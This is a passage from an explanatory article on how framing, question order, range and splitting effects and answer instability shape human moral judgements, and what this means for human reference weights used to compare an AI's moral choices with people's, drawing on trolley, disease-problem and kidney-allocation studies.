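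Barak-Corren and Bazerman applied the same comparison to the switch and drop versions of the trolley problem. When participants saw the cases together, they tended to abandon the distinction between means and side effects that people usually draw when judging the cases separately. Some approved of acting in both cases and others in neither.

The order effects in earlier experiments mostly made people judge the switch more harshly. Joint evaluation can instead push people in opposite directions, so opinion could become more polarised while the average stays much the same. A human reference made up only of averages would not show this polarisation.

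In further experiments, participants who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more repugnant. People are therefore likely to give more weight to the number of lives in a format like the Moral Machine's, which displays both groups, than in a questionnaire that mentions one number at a time. Both formats influence how people weigh the number of lives against how somebody dies.

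### The range shown and the number of headings

Instead of presenting cases, researchers sometimes ask people to state the weights directly, for instance by dividing 100 points between saving lives and saving money. This question has no definite answer unless people know how many lives and how much money are involved.

Suppose the available programmes differ by up to 100 lives and $40 million, and somebody gives 60 points to lives and 40 to money. Each life gets 60 / 100 = 0.6 points and each million dollars gets 40 / 40 = 1 point, so the implied price of a life is $0.6 million. Now suppose the programmes differ by at most 10 lives. To keep the same price, the person should give lives only about 13 points and money 87. If they stay with 60 and 40 because lives are "more important", each life gets 6 points and the implied price rises to $6 million.

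The decision analysts Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in the early 1990s that when the range changes, people tend to adjust their stated weights less than consistency requires. A reference built from such weights therefore depends on the examples people had in mind, and when they are asked a general question such as "how important is age?", they have to imagine their own. The Moral Machine's age slider at least used pictures to fix the range, from a baby to an elderly person.

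Weights calculated from choices also depend on the range, but for a better reason. The AMCE for saving more lives should be larger when the dilemmas set five people against one than when they set two against one, because more is at stake. This dependence leads to an error only when someone compares weights from tests with different ranges as though they measured the same thing.

Stated weights also depend on how finely the researcher divides a value. In 1988, Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported that an attribute received more weight in total when they split it into parts. One likely reason is that people start by spreading points fairly evenly over the headings they see.

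Suppose a researcher asks people to divide 100 points among the number of lives, obedience to the law and the victims' personal features. An even split gives each heading about 33 points. If the researcher replaces "personal features" with age, gender, fitness and status, an even split across the six headings gives the four personal features a total of about 67. Someone who corrects for half of this increase would still give the personal features 50 points, although their values have not changed.

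Most of the research on range and splitting concerns personal or business decisions, so the size of these effects on moral weights is uncertain. The Moral Machine's main results are less exposed to splitting, because visitors chose between whole accidents and never divided points among headings. But the designers' list of factors still affects the sum of the differences between human and AI weights. Age, gender, fitness and status are four of the nine terms in the distance score, and combining them into one factor would have given personal features a smaller share of the total.

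## How many people change their answers

Most of the shifts described so far are differences between group averages. Researchers can use these to work out how far a human reference moves when the frame changes, but not how many people would change their answers. If few people would, most of the answers reflect values that people hold under any wording, but if many would, the reference may be a poor guide to any individual's values, even when its average hardly moves.

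### What the disease problem leaves open

In the disease problem, 72 per cent of students chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22 per cent chose it when they were described as deaths. Each student saw only one version but would presumably have given some answer to the other, so there are four possible pairs of answers. The published percentages are consistent with very different proportions of students giving each pair.

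| Choice in the gain frame | Choice in the loss frame | Share if as few as possible switch | Share if as many as possible switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble | Gamble | 28% | 6% |
| Sure option | Gamble | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble | Sure option | 0% | 22% |

To see where the limits come from, let s be the percentage who choose the sure option both times, w the percentage who move with the frame (from the sure option to the gamble when gains become losses), and a the percentage who move against it. Then

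s + w = 72 and s + a = 22, so w − a = 50

and the total who switch is w + a = 50 + 2a. Since a cannot be less than 0 or more than 22, between 50 and 94 per cent of the students would have answered differently in the two frames. The rest, between 6 and 50 per cent, are consistent choosers, people who pick the same option under every frame tested.

The figure is exactly 50 per cent if nobody moves against the frame, but some people probably do. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, cite an experiment in which the framing effect depended on how people read the numbers. The effect appeared among those who took "200" to mean at least 200, and disappeared among those who took it to mean exactly 200. It was reversed among the minority who took it to mean at most 200. An undecided person could also move against the frame by chance.

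If two groups each see a different frame and shares p and q choose the same option, the share of people who would switch between frames lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. A smaller framing effect therefore doesn't guarantee fewer switchers. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports results for the disease problem from 42 countries during the pandemic, where 66 per cent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 37 per cent in the loss frame. Between about 30 and 97 per cent of those people could switch. If half of each group chose the sure option, there would be no framing effect, but anywhere from none to all of them might switch.

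The limits are much tighter when most people agree. Mandel and Kapler imagine an experiment in which 90 per cent of people choose the sure option in one frame and 75 per cent choose it in the other. The difference could easily be statistically significant, but at most 35 per cent of people could be changing their answer between frames.

### Do four in five judgements survive a change of frame?

Demaree-Cotton used the difference between groups' answers to estimate how often a frame determines a moral judgement, meaning that the person would have reached a contrary judgement if only the frame had changed. One of her examples is a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants judged the lie to a stranger first and the same lie to a friend last, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse. In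 the opposite order, 66 per cent did. She concludes that a participant had a 22 per cent chance of answering differently in the other order.

She repeated this calculation for 30 statistically significant framing effects. The share of judgements that would stay the same ranged from 60 to 96 per cent and averaged about 80.

By the rule above, between 22 and 46 per cent of participants would change their answer about the car sale if the frame changed, so between 54 and 78 per cent would give the same answer under both frames. Demaree-Cotton gets a single number because she assumes that nobody moves against the frame. For example, somebody who calls an act wrong under the frame that favours "right" would also call it wrong under the frame that favours "wrong".

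McDonald and colleagues reject the inference because a difference between two groups does not give the probability that the frame determined a randomly selected person's judgement. It also hides differences between people and between kinds of judgement. They are right, but the experiments still set an upper limit on average stability. Sampling error aside, it could be lower than 80 per cent but not higher.

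The results that showed no framing effect are harder to interpret than Demaree-Cotton suggests. She leaves them out of the average but says one can imagine their stability as approaching 100 per cent. In one, two groups of ethics PhDs saw the preceding cases in different orders, and 56 per cent of each group agreed that actively killing one person to save others is worse than allowing one person to die. Up to 88 per cent could still have answered differently if they had seen the other order, though so many would be very surprising.

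McDonald and colleagues also say their meta-analysis shows moral judgements to be less reliable than she thinks, but their pooled effect does not establish this. It corresponds to a gap of about 22 points between frames, nearly the same as the average gap in her list, and their correction for unpublished studies makes it smaller. They included 19 articles with within-subjects designs and 86 with between-subjects designs, but a pooled d from either kind measures the average shift, not how many people changed their answers.

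Demaree-Cotton also points out that if frames determine 20 per cent of judgements, one person in five might always follow the frame, or everybody might follow it a fifth of the time. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. Anyone building a human reference could analyse the answers of people who always follow the frame separately, but only if such a group exists.

These possibilities also imply different amounts of switching. Suppose that every student in the disease problem chose partly at random, with a 72 per cent chance of picking the sure option in the gain frame and a 22 per cent chance in the loss frame. The share giving different answers in the two frames would be

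0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22 ≈ 0.62

or 62 per cent, including 6 per cent who moved against the frame by chance. About 40 per cent would also change their answer if they saw the gain version twice. If half the students followed the frame every time and the other half never did, 50 per cent would switch between frames, and nobody would change their answer when the same version was repeated. The original experiment would have produced 72 and 22 per cent in either case.

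Counting switches also misses changes in how strongly people hold a view. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that framing can affect the strength of moral intuitions even when the verdicts are fairly stable. Such changes would hardly affect a reference built from two-way choices, but they would shift one built from average ratings. If a person goes from 6 to 5 on a 7-point scale, for example, the average falls even though they haven't changed sides.

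### Showing the same people every frame

The obvious way to count people who change their answers is to show each person every frame. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) argues that between-subjects designs, which show each person only one frame, cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of how far framing affects moral judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. The limit to "some" matters because a person can be consistent about one kind of case and easily swayed on another.

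A within-subjects design can undercount switchers, because people may notice that two questions are the same and make their answers match. Mandel and Kapler describe an experiment that suggests this happens. People who enjoy effortful thinking were as susceptible to framing as everyone else when they saw one version of a problem, but they were more consistent when they saw both. In another experiment, a week separated the two versions and this trait made no difference. One explanation is that people with this trait are no less influenced by the wording but are better at spotting the repetition, which is harder after a week.

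Mandel and Kapler looked for a measure of thinking style that could identify consistent choosers without showing people both versions. They ran two experiments with 506 people, using a version of the disease problem about money. None of their measures, which included cognitive reflection and open-mindedness, predicted who would choose in line with the frame. But each person saw only one frame, so the experiments are a weak test of who would switch. Someone who always prefers the sure option counts as following the frame if they get the gain version, and as resisting it if they get the loss version.

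Counting switchers can also overstate the effect of framing, because some people would have changed their answer even if the frame had stayed the same. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens.

### How often people change their answers anyway

Some answers change within a single sitting. In an experiment reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people judged two dilemmas each, giving a verdict and a level of confidence before and after an intervening task. In the control group, 5.3 per cent of judgements weakened. Among people who saw a summary of how divided or how certain others were, the figure was between 10.6 and 15.9 per cent. Without the control group, a researcher might have attributed all of that weakening to the summaries.

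People change their answers more over a week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save several lives. The dilemmas included the footbridge case and one about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not do it), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later, they rated the same cases in the same order, with only the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious.

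On average, 49 per cent of ratings were different the second time, by about two points. About half of these changes left people on the same side of the scale, but 14 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, and another 11 per cent moved on to it or off it. Crossings were least common for the surgeon case (8 per cent) and most common for a case about diverting poisonous gas (20 per cent). They averaged 3.6 points out of a possible six, so they can't all have come from people wavering between 3 and 5.

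The crossings were spread across many people. Forty-six per cent of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33 per cent did so on one dilemma, and 21 per cent on two or more. If everyone had been equally likely to cross on any given dilemma, and each crossing had been independent of the others, about 41 per cent would never have crossed, which is only slightly below the observed figure. At least over a week, it seems more likely that most people change their answers occasionally than that a small group changes them all the time. We don't yet know whether susceptibility to framing is spread in the same way.

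People may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as a conversation during the week. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 of them. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16 per cent said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Self-reports are imperfect, but together the results suggest that most of the changes did not come from reflection.

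The 14 per cent isn't directly comparable with the gaps found in framing experiments, because it counts everyone who crosses the midpoint, while a framing gap is the net change after switches in opposite directions cancel. If half of the people who cross go each way, the average answer stays the same. The published average gap of 22 points between gain and loss framing therefore implies that at least 22 per cent of people would switch, and random changes of mind can't explain it in a large experiment. The 4.6-point effect of question polarity implies a minimum of only 4.6 per cent, so a within-subjects experiment on polarity could easily record more ordinary changes of mind than changes caused by framing.

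### Choosing between kidney patients

In sacrificial dilemmas, people choose whether to act or do nothing, while in the car dilemmas they choose which of two groups to spare. Two kidney allocation studies are closer to the car dilemmas because participants choose between two patients with different features. These studies also repeat cases many times, so researchers can measure response stability (how often people give their own usual answer).

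Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between two patients who needed the only available kidney, and six of these comparisons were repeated in every session. The first study analysed responses from 19 people. The second analysed responses from 52 and showed each repeated comparison twice per session. The patients in the second study differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, how much they could work after the transplant, and their weight.

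In the second study's easy cases, at least 99 per cent of choices favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. In the controversial cases, they did so between 86 and 88 per cent of the time. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two dependents. The second would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. The first patient was favoured in 63 per cent of choices, and participants gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer in any of the six cases.

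A response stability of 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure counts a person's most frequent answer and so can't fall below 50 per cent. Somebody who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would score about 59 per cent on average. Two answers taken at random from the same person would disagree more than 14 per cent of the time, because either one could be the less frequent answer. In the controversial cases, they would disagree about a fifth of the time, by a rough calculation from the averages and the spread between people.

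Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. After each choice in the second study, participants had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took between 1 and 5 seconds longer, on average, to give an unusual answer than to give their usual one. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain the instability either, since the patients in one of the easy cases differed on all five.

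The better explanation is that some choices are close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores. If A_j and B_j are the two patients' values on feature j, and β_j is the weight that a person gives to it, the model says

log[P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_j × (A_j − B_j)

The right-hand side is the difference between the patients' priority scores. When the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. At 1.8 they choose A about 86 per cent of the time, and at 4.6 about 99 per cent. As the model predicts, people changed their answers more often on controversial cases when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

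In this model, a person with fixed weights can still give different answers, and a change of frame affects close cases most. If a rewording added 0.5 to the difference in A's favour, the chance of choosing A would rise from 50 to 62 per cent in a tie, but only from 99.0 to 99.4 per cent in an easy case. This is a prediction, since the study did not vary the wording. If it holds, cases where people contradict themselves are a good place to look for framing effects.

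### Whether the weights change too

A person might also give different answers because the weight they give each factor has changed. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a separate decision model to each person's answers in each session, then comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for models of different people.

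Much of the disagreement within a person comes from fitting models to only 60 choices. The researchers invented a decision-maker who always applied the same rules in the same order, starting with time on the waiting list. Models fitted to different sessions of this decision-maker's choices agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, so about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement could be estimation error. The comparison with other people is also not quite fair, because the models of other people used all of each person's sessions and so had more data.

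A larger follow-up gives better evidence that the weights change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed valid answers from 404 people, who each took part in three to five sessions. The patients now had eight features, and six cases were repeated twice in every session. These ranged from the simplest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

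The fitted models also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Estimation error alone should not produce this pattern, because the number of choices was 60 whether the gap was a day or a week. The way people decided seems to have changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed without any clear direction. Relying on fewer features could mean that a person had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored with comparing kidney patients, and the choices would look the same in either case.

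These participants may also have been unusually conscientious. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only about a third gave valid answers in three or more sessions. People in a typical one-off survey might give less stable answers, because the sample includes those who would not have come back. Unstable answers also limit how well any model can predict what an individual will answer.

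### The shuffled layout

The instability reported in both kidney studies includes some order effect as well as ordinary instability, because both studies shuffled the layout between repeats. The patients could swap sides of the screen, and their features could be listed in a different order. This made repeated cases harder to recognise, but it also changed the frame. Someone who gives extra weight to the feature at the top of the list would seem unstable even if they always gave the same answer to the same screen.

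The easy cases show that few participants can have simply picked the same side every time. A person who always picked the patient on the left would have a response stability of about 59 per cent over 20 showings, in easy and controversial cases alike. The average for easy cases in the second of Boerstler and colleagues' studies was about 99 per cent, so no more than 2 or 3 per cent of participants can have behaved this way. Layout could still affect which patient people pick when the choice is close, and most of the instability was in close choices.

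Order cannot fully explain unstable answers in general, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept the order of the dilemmas fixed between the first two rounds and still saw 14 per cent of ratings cross the midpoint. But their dilemmas and response format were too different from the kidney study's to isolate the order effect by subtracting one rate of change from the other. A future kidney study could repeat some cases exactly as they first appeared and others with a new layout, then estimate the order effect from the difference between the two rates of change.

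## Whether framing effects are errors

An exact count of the people who change their answers would not show whether they had made a mistake. They may have a settled value that the wording distorts, or they may have learned something different from each version of the question. They may also have had no settled value before being asked, or have several values that conflict. A human reference measures something different in each case, and looking for a correct wording makes sense only in some of them.

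### A settled value that the frame distorts

On the traditional view, people have a settled value and the frame distorts their report of it. If the AMCE for age is 0.50 under one wording and 0.30 under another, these are two biased measurements of the same weight. The true weight could lie between them, say at 0.40, or outside that range if both wordings bias answers in the same direction. A human reference collected under one frame therefore measures the value plus that frame's bias.

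The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong bases a broader argument on framing effects, about whether people can trust their moral intuitions at all. As Demaree-Cotton presents it, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
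2. If a change of frame can alter a moral intuition, that intuition is unreliable wherever this happens.
3. Changes of frame can alter people's moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. Therefore, people's moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The conclusion contradicts moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. The second premise relies on the idea that wording cannot change what is right, so someone who would call diverting the trolley wrong in the "kill" version and right in the "save" version must be mistaken in one of them, although the experiment does not show which.

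Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong. Eyesight sometimes misleads people, but few philosophers conclude that people should stop believing what they see. She thinks intuitions are unreliable only if the frame is sufficiently likely to determine the verdict, and that the third premise needs the same qualification. She estimates that the frame determines about 20 per cent of judgements, well below the 45 per cent chance of error in Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief.

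That estimate is only a lower limit, but switching produces fewer errors than the comparison suggests. On a yes-or-no question, a person who switches answers between frames is wrong under one and right under the other. If both frames are equally common and 20 per cent of people switch, framing makes 10 per cent of judgements wrong. For framing alone to make 45 per cent of judgements wrong, 90 per cent of people would have to switch. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore needs either much larger framing effects than most experiments have found or a stricter standard of reliability.

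Demaree-Cotton also suspects that the experiments exaggerate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views. Outside ethics, framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau says that no change of wording would shake his belief that torturing a child is wrong. But McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing effects would be a problem even if they changed only a minority of judgements, and only slightly. One reason to agree is that people outside a laboratory rarely know when a frame is influencing them, so they cannot tell which of their judgements to distrust.

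Another reply comes from intuitionists who follow the philosopher W. D. Ross. They claim to know by intuition only what counts for or against an act, not what somebody should do overall. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) argues that framing effects on verdicts about trolley cases do not threaten this kind of intuition. He may be right, but the reply does little to help anyone build a human reference. A value weighting is supposed to show how much each consideration counts, and people can disagree about that even if they all agree that a death counts against throwing the switch.

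Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is also about moral truth, while a human reference only has to describe what people value. The argument applies to a reference only if people have a settled value that their answers can misrepresent, and both versions of the question contain the same information.

### Frames that convey different information

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that the two versions of the disease problem do not mean the same thing to most readers. In one of his experiments, people chose between programmes to help 600 people in a war-torn region, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. Most (64 per cent) had read it as "at least" that many, 30 per cent as "exactly" and 6 per cent as "at most". Only those who had read it as "at least" showed the usual framing effect.

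Suppose a reader expects 300 survivors from "200 people will be saved", because some of the others might live too, but only 100 from "400 people will die". The gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions. A reader who cares only about the expected number of survivors should then choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. The switch would be consistent, and the researcher would be wrong to call the two versions equivalent.

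Small additions to the text change how people read the numbers. When Mandel stated what would happen to all 600 people, only 24 per cent read the number as a minimum, and the framing effect disappeared. In another experiment, he explained that only 200 doses of a vaccine were available. Most people then took "200 saved" as a maximum and "400 will die" as a minimum, which are equivalent. An earlier experiment with the same explanation had found no framing effect.

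This evidence is limited because people reported their reading after choosing and may have adjusted it to fit the choice. A more direct test is to add the word "exactly". Mandel tried this with about 38 people in each condition. With the original wording, 58 per cent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26 per cent in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent, but the reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant.

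Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the added word "exactly". They reported the result in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the "exactly" wording in his classes for years. In the two most recent years, with 250 people, 63 per cent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25 per cent in the loss frame.

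Incomplete descriptions accounted for more than half of the framing effect in DeKay's 2026 experiment. With the standard wording, the share of participants choosing the gamble rose from 24 per cent in the gain frame to 48 per cent in the loss frame. When both options were fully described, it rose from 25 to 35 per cent, a 10-point difference that incomplete descriptions cannot explain. Most earlier experiments with complete descriptions had found no effect, but those experiments were typically small.

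A speaker's choice of frame can also convey information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "80 per cent survive" and "20 per cent die" are logically equivalent, but doctors do not choose between them at random, so a patient can learn something from the choice.

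If speakers are more likely to use description A when some background condition C holds, then hearing A should raise the listener's confidence in C. In symbols, with A and B as the two available descriptions,

if P(A | C) > P(A | not C), then P(C | A) > P(C | B)

Suppose that doctors mention survival 70 per cent of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. A patient who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20) ≈ 64 per cent after hearing about survival, and at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30) ≈ 33 per cent after hearing about deaths. A patient who ignored the doctor's wording would therefore be ignoring evidence about the treatment.

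People do seem to choose and interpret descriptions this way. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. They were then asked to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full.

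In another experiment, people valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60% of shots". In a separate group, those who read about the shots he made guessed that typical players made fewer shots than did those who read about his misses. The researchers then gave those guesses to a new group, along with a complete description of the player's record. This group's ratings showed a similar difference, even though they saw neither frame. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller framing effect, but they were as susceptible as everyone else to the framing of a medical treatment.

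This is strong evidence for framing effects on the evaluation of a single item, such as a player or a treatment. It is less helpful for the disease problem, where both programmes are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. McKenzie and Sher's account would have to explain why a speaker's decision to talk about lives saved is a reason to prefer the sure option, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. The account also fits poorly with the order effects among philosophers who already knew the trolley cases, since the order gave them no new facts about the trolley.

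Misunderstandings can also make people seem to disagree about values. In experiments by James Andow in 2018, more than a quarter of participants denied that an innocent bystander's death counts against pushing that bystander in front of a trolley. Dabbagh suspected that they were instead answering whether to push the bystander overall. He repeated two of the experiments with 427 and 399 people. Half saw the original statements. The others first said whether the person in the scenario should act, then read that each statement concerned one aspect of the act on its own.

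Agreement rose from 70 to 90 per cent in one experiment and from 66 to 87 per cent in the other. The order effect also disappeared. With the original wording, 91 per cent of those who saw the switch case first agreed that saving five people counts in favour of throwing the switch, but only 62 per cent of those who saw it after the push case did. With the new wording, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent.

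Dabbagh also replaced the six-point scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree", so we cannot tell from the experiments which change mattered. The new text described a death as "a negative aspect" of the act, which made it hard to disagree. Still, much of the original disagreement probably came from the question, and a reference built from those answers would have recorded it as a difference in values.

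If framing effects come from information the framing conveys, a human reference can correctly record what people think about the question as they understood it. The comparison with a model fails when the model gets a version that conveys different information, such as a fuller description than people saw. The response format can also convey information. McKenzie and colleagues note that people may take a default setting as a recommendation. This is another reason to be cautious about the Moral Machine's sliders, because the software set each one's starting position.

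### Values that people settle only when asked

If Slovic is right that people often construct a preference when asked for it, they may have no earlier value for the frame to distort. In a related argument, McKenzie and colleagues point out that description invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that a person comparing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They see no good reason why a rational person's values should be that precise.

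Indifference is easy to confuse with the lack of a preference, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. If one of two rescue plans is changed to save one more person, someone who was exactly indifferent between the plans must now prefer the improved one, while someone with no settled preference may still be undecided.

A person might think that saving one child is worth saving between two and three adults, and have no more exact view than that. This person would save 10 children rather than 15 adults, and 35 adults rather than 10 children. But their values do not rank 10 children against 25 adults, or against 26. If they choose the children under one wording and the adults under another, neither choice conflicts with their values.

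A human reference would then measure where in the range a particular frame led people to settle. Rates of 2.2 and 2.8 adults per child could describe this person equally well, and a single published weight would not show how wide the range was.

Two answers that are reasonable separately can be bad together. Suppose the same person first saves 10 children rather than 25 adults, then, in a differently worded case, saves 22 adults rather than another 10 children. In total, 10 children and 22 adults survive. The opposite choices would have saved 10 children and 25 adults, three more lives. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can combine badly in this way, and cite a pair of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky designed in 1984 to show it.

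They suggest that people often avoid such losses by staying consistent with their first answer, even if it was arbitrary. This would fit the smaller framing effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in the second of their two disease scenarios. If so, consistent answers from one sitting are weak evidence of a settled value, since a different first question might have produced a different consistent set.

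The kidney studies are compatible with this account, because participants were most inconsistent when the two patients were nearly matched. But a person with precise weights who sometimes makes mistakes would show the same pattern. A better test would be to make one patient's case slightly stronger and check whether people who had been undecided now consistently chose that patient.

### Stable intuitions that conflict

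Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, thinks that the intuitions behind framing effects may be perfectly stable. He has three intuitions about the disease problem at once: the sure option seems right when the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble seems right when they are described as deaths, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between the two. They cannot all be correct, but he keeps having them, much as people still see a visual illusion after learning how it works.

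Knobe contrasts framing with priming, the supposed power of small cues such as a dirty desk to change people's moral judgements. Psychologists once treated both as evidence that judgements are easy to sway. Many priming results in social psychology have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have replicated well. He concludes that framing needs an explanation that does not imply that people's judgements are unstable in general.

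That is a good reason to look for another explanation, but "perfectly stable" is too strong for difficult dilemmas. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas after about a week, 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint, although the wording was essentially the same. Knobe's account would work better if it held that people's intuitions are mostly stable and that the frame affects which one they act on.

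McKenzie and colleagues count conflicts between values as another source of incomplete preferences. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt a duty to leave home and fight the Nazis but also a duty to stay with his mother. He lacked a principle for deciding between the two duties, though he may have been clear about each. In such conflicts, a human reference would record which consideration a frame brought to people's attention. People could give the same answer to the same frame year after year without showing how they would weigh the considerations together.

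The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that responding to frames can be rational. In *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022), his main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, and prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

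Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be cyclical if Agamemnon were ranking bare outcomes, but Bermúdez argues that people always choose between outcomes under some description. He thinks such preferences can be rational when a decision involves several values that no single description captures. He does not extend this defense to ordinary responses to the disease problem, because people usually fail to notice that its two versions are equivalent.

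Weisel and Zultan (2022) object in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Considering each aspect by itself, Agamemnon can rank obedience above failing the fleet, and failing the fleet above murder. But the sacrifice is both obedience and murder, and he has to decide whether the combination is better or worse than abandoning the war. On this view, he faces an ordinary but difficult trade-off.

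The objection is persuasive for a human reference, because a value weighting is meant to show how people combine such aspects, and a question that mentions only obedience or only murder cannot show that. Bermúdez could reply that some people never manage to combine them, in which case those people would have no overall weight to measure.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different reactions when people see both frames side by side, and they differ on what should make the framing effect disappear.

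| Explanation | Expected reaction to seeing both frames | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted value | People regret the difference and settle on one answer | Noticing that the versions are equivalent |
| Different information | People defend the difference by pointing to what each version told them | Stating the missing facts |
| No settled value | People see no strong reason to prefer either answer | Making one option clearly better |
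| Conflicting intuitions | People feel torn and still find both answers appealing | Finding a principle that settles the conflict |

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people regard their own framing effects as errors. They wrote in 1984 that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid risk in one version, take it in the other, and be consistent. This description fits Knobe's idea of conflicting intuitions at least as well as it fits the idea of a distorted value. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for how many people reacted this way.

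In 1993, Deborah Frisch found that among people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another said afterwards that they should have treated the versions the same. The rest, about a third in the first experiment and half in the second, did not think they had made an error.

McKenzie and colleagues report a newer experiment in which people answered both versions and rated, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to respond to them differently. The average rating was 0.4, slightly towards reasonable, with 1.3 among people who had shown a framing effect and 0.1 among the others. The researchers then presented one argument for description invariance and another that different descriptions can highlight different legitimate goals. Neither argument made much difference. These results cover only the 53 per cent of participants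 who correctly answered a question about the arguments.

In a similar experiment, 45 per cent of people rated the leanness of minced beef differently when the label changed from "85% lean" to "15% fat". After seeing the labels together, 15 per cent of all participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Only 2 per cent made changes after reading arguments for and against treating the labels alike. If most of the differences had been mistakes that people wanted to correct, more people should have made their ratings match.

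People may defend the difference between their two answers simply because they have just given both, so their endorsement does not prove that the difference was reasonable. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that took a different approach and got rather different results. A more informative experiment would ask people why they changed their answers, then supply the missing facts or slightly improve one option. Someone who says that a label suggested the beef was unusually fatty should stop responding to the label after learning how much fat is typical. Someone torn between saving a child and saving two adults already has all the relevant facts, so more information is unlikely to settle the choice.

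## How framing changes an AI's score

People's framing effects also change an AI's distance score, whatever causes them. Calculating the size of the change mostly takes arithmetic, and the framing experiments provide many of the numbers.

### Why more respondents do not help

Suppose researchers pick some frames at random from all the reasonable ways to ask a question, and then pick people at random to answer. Their average can be wrong because these frames happen to push answers one way, or because these people happen to hold unusual views. Roughly,

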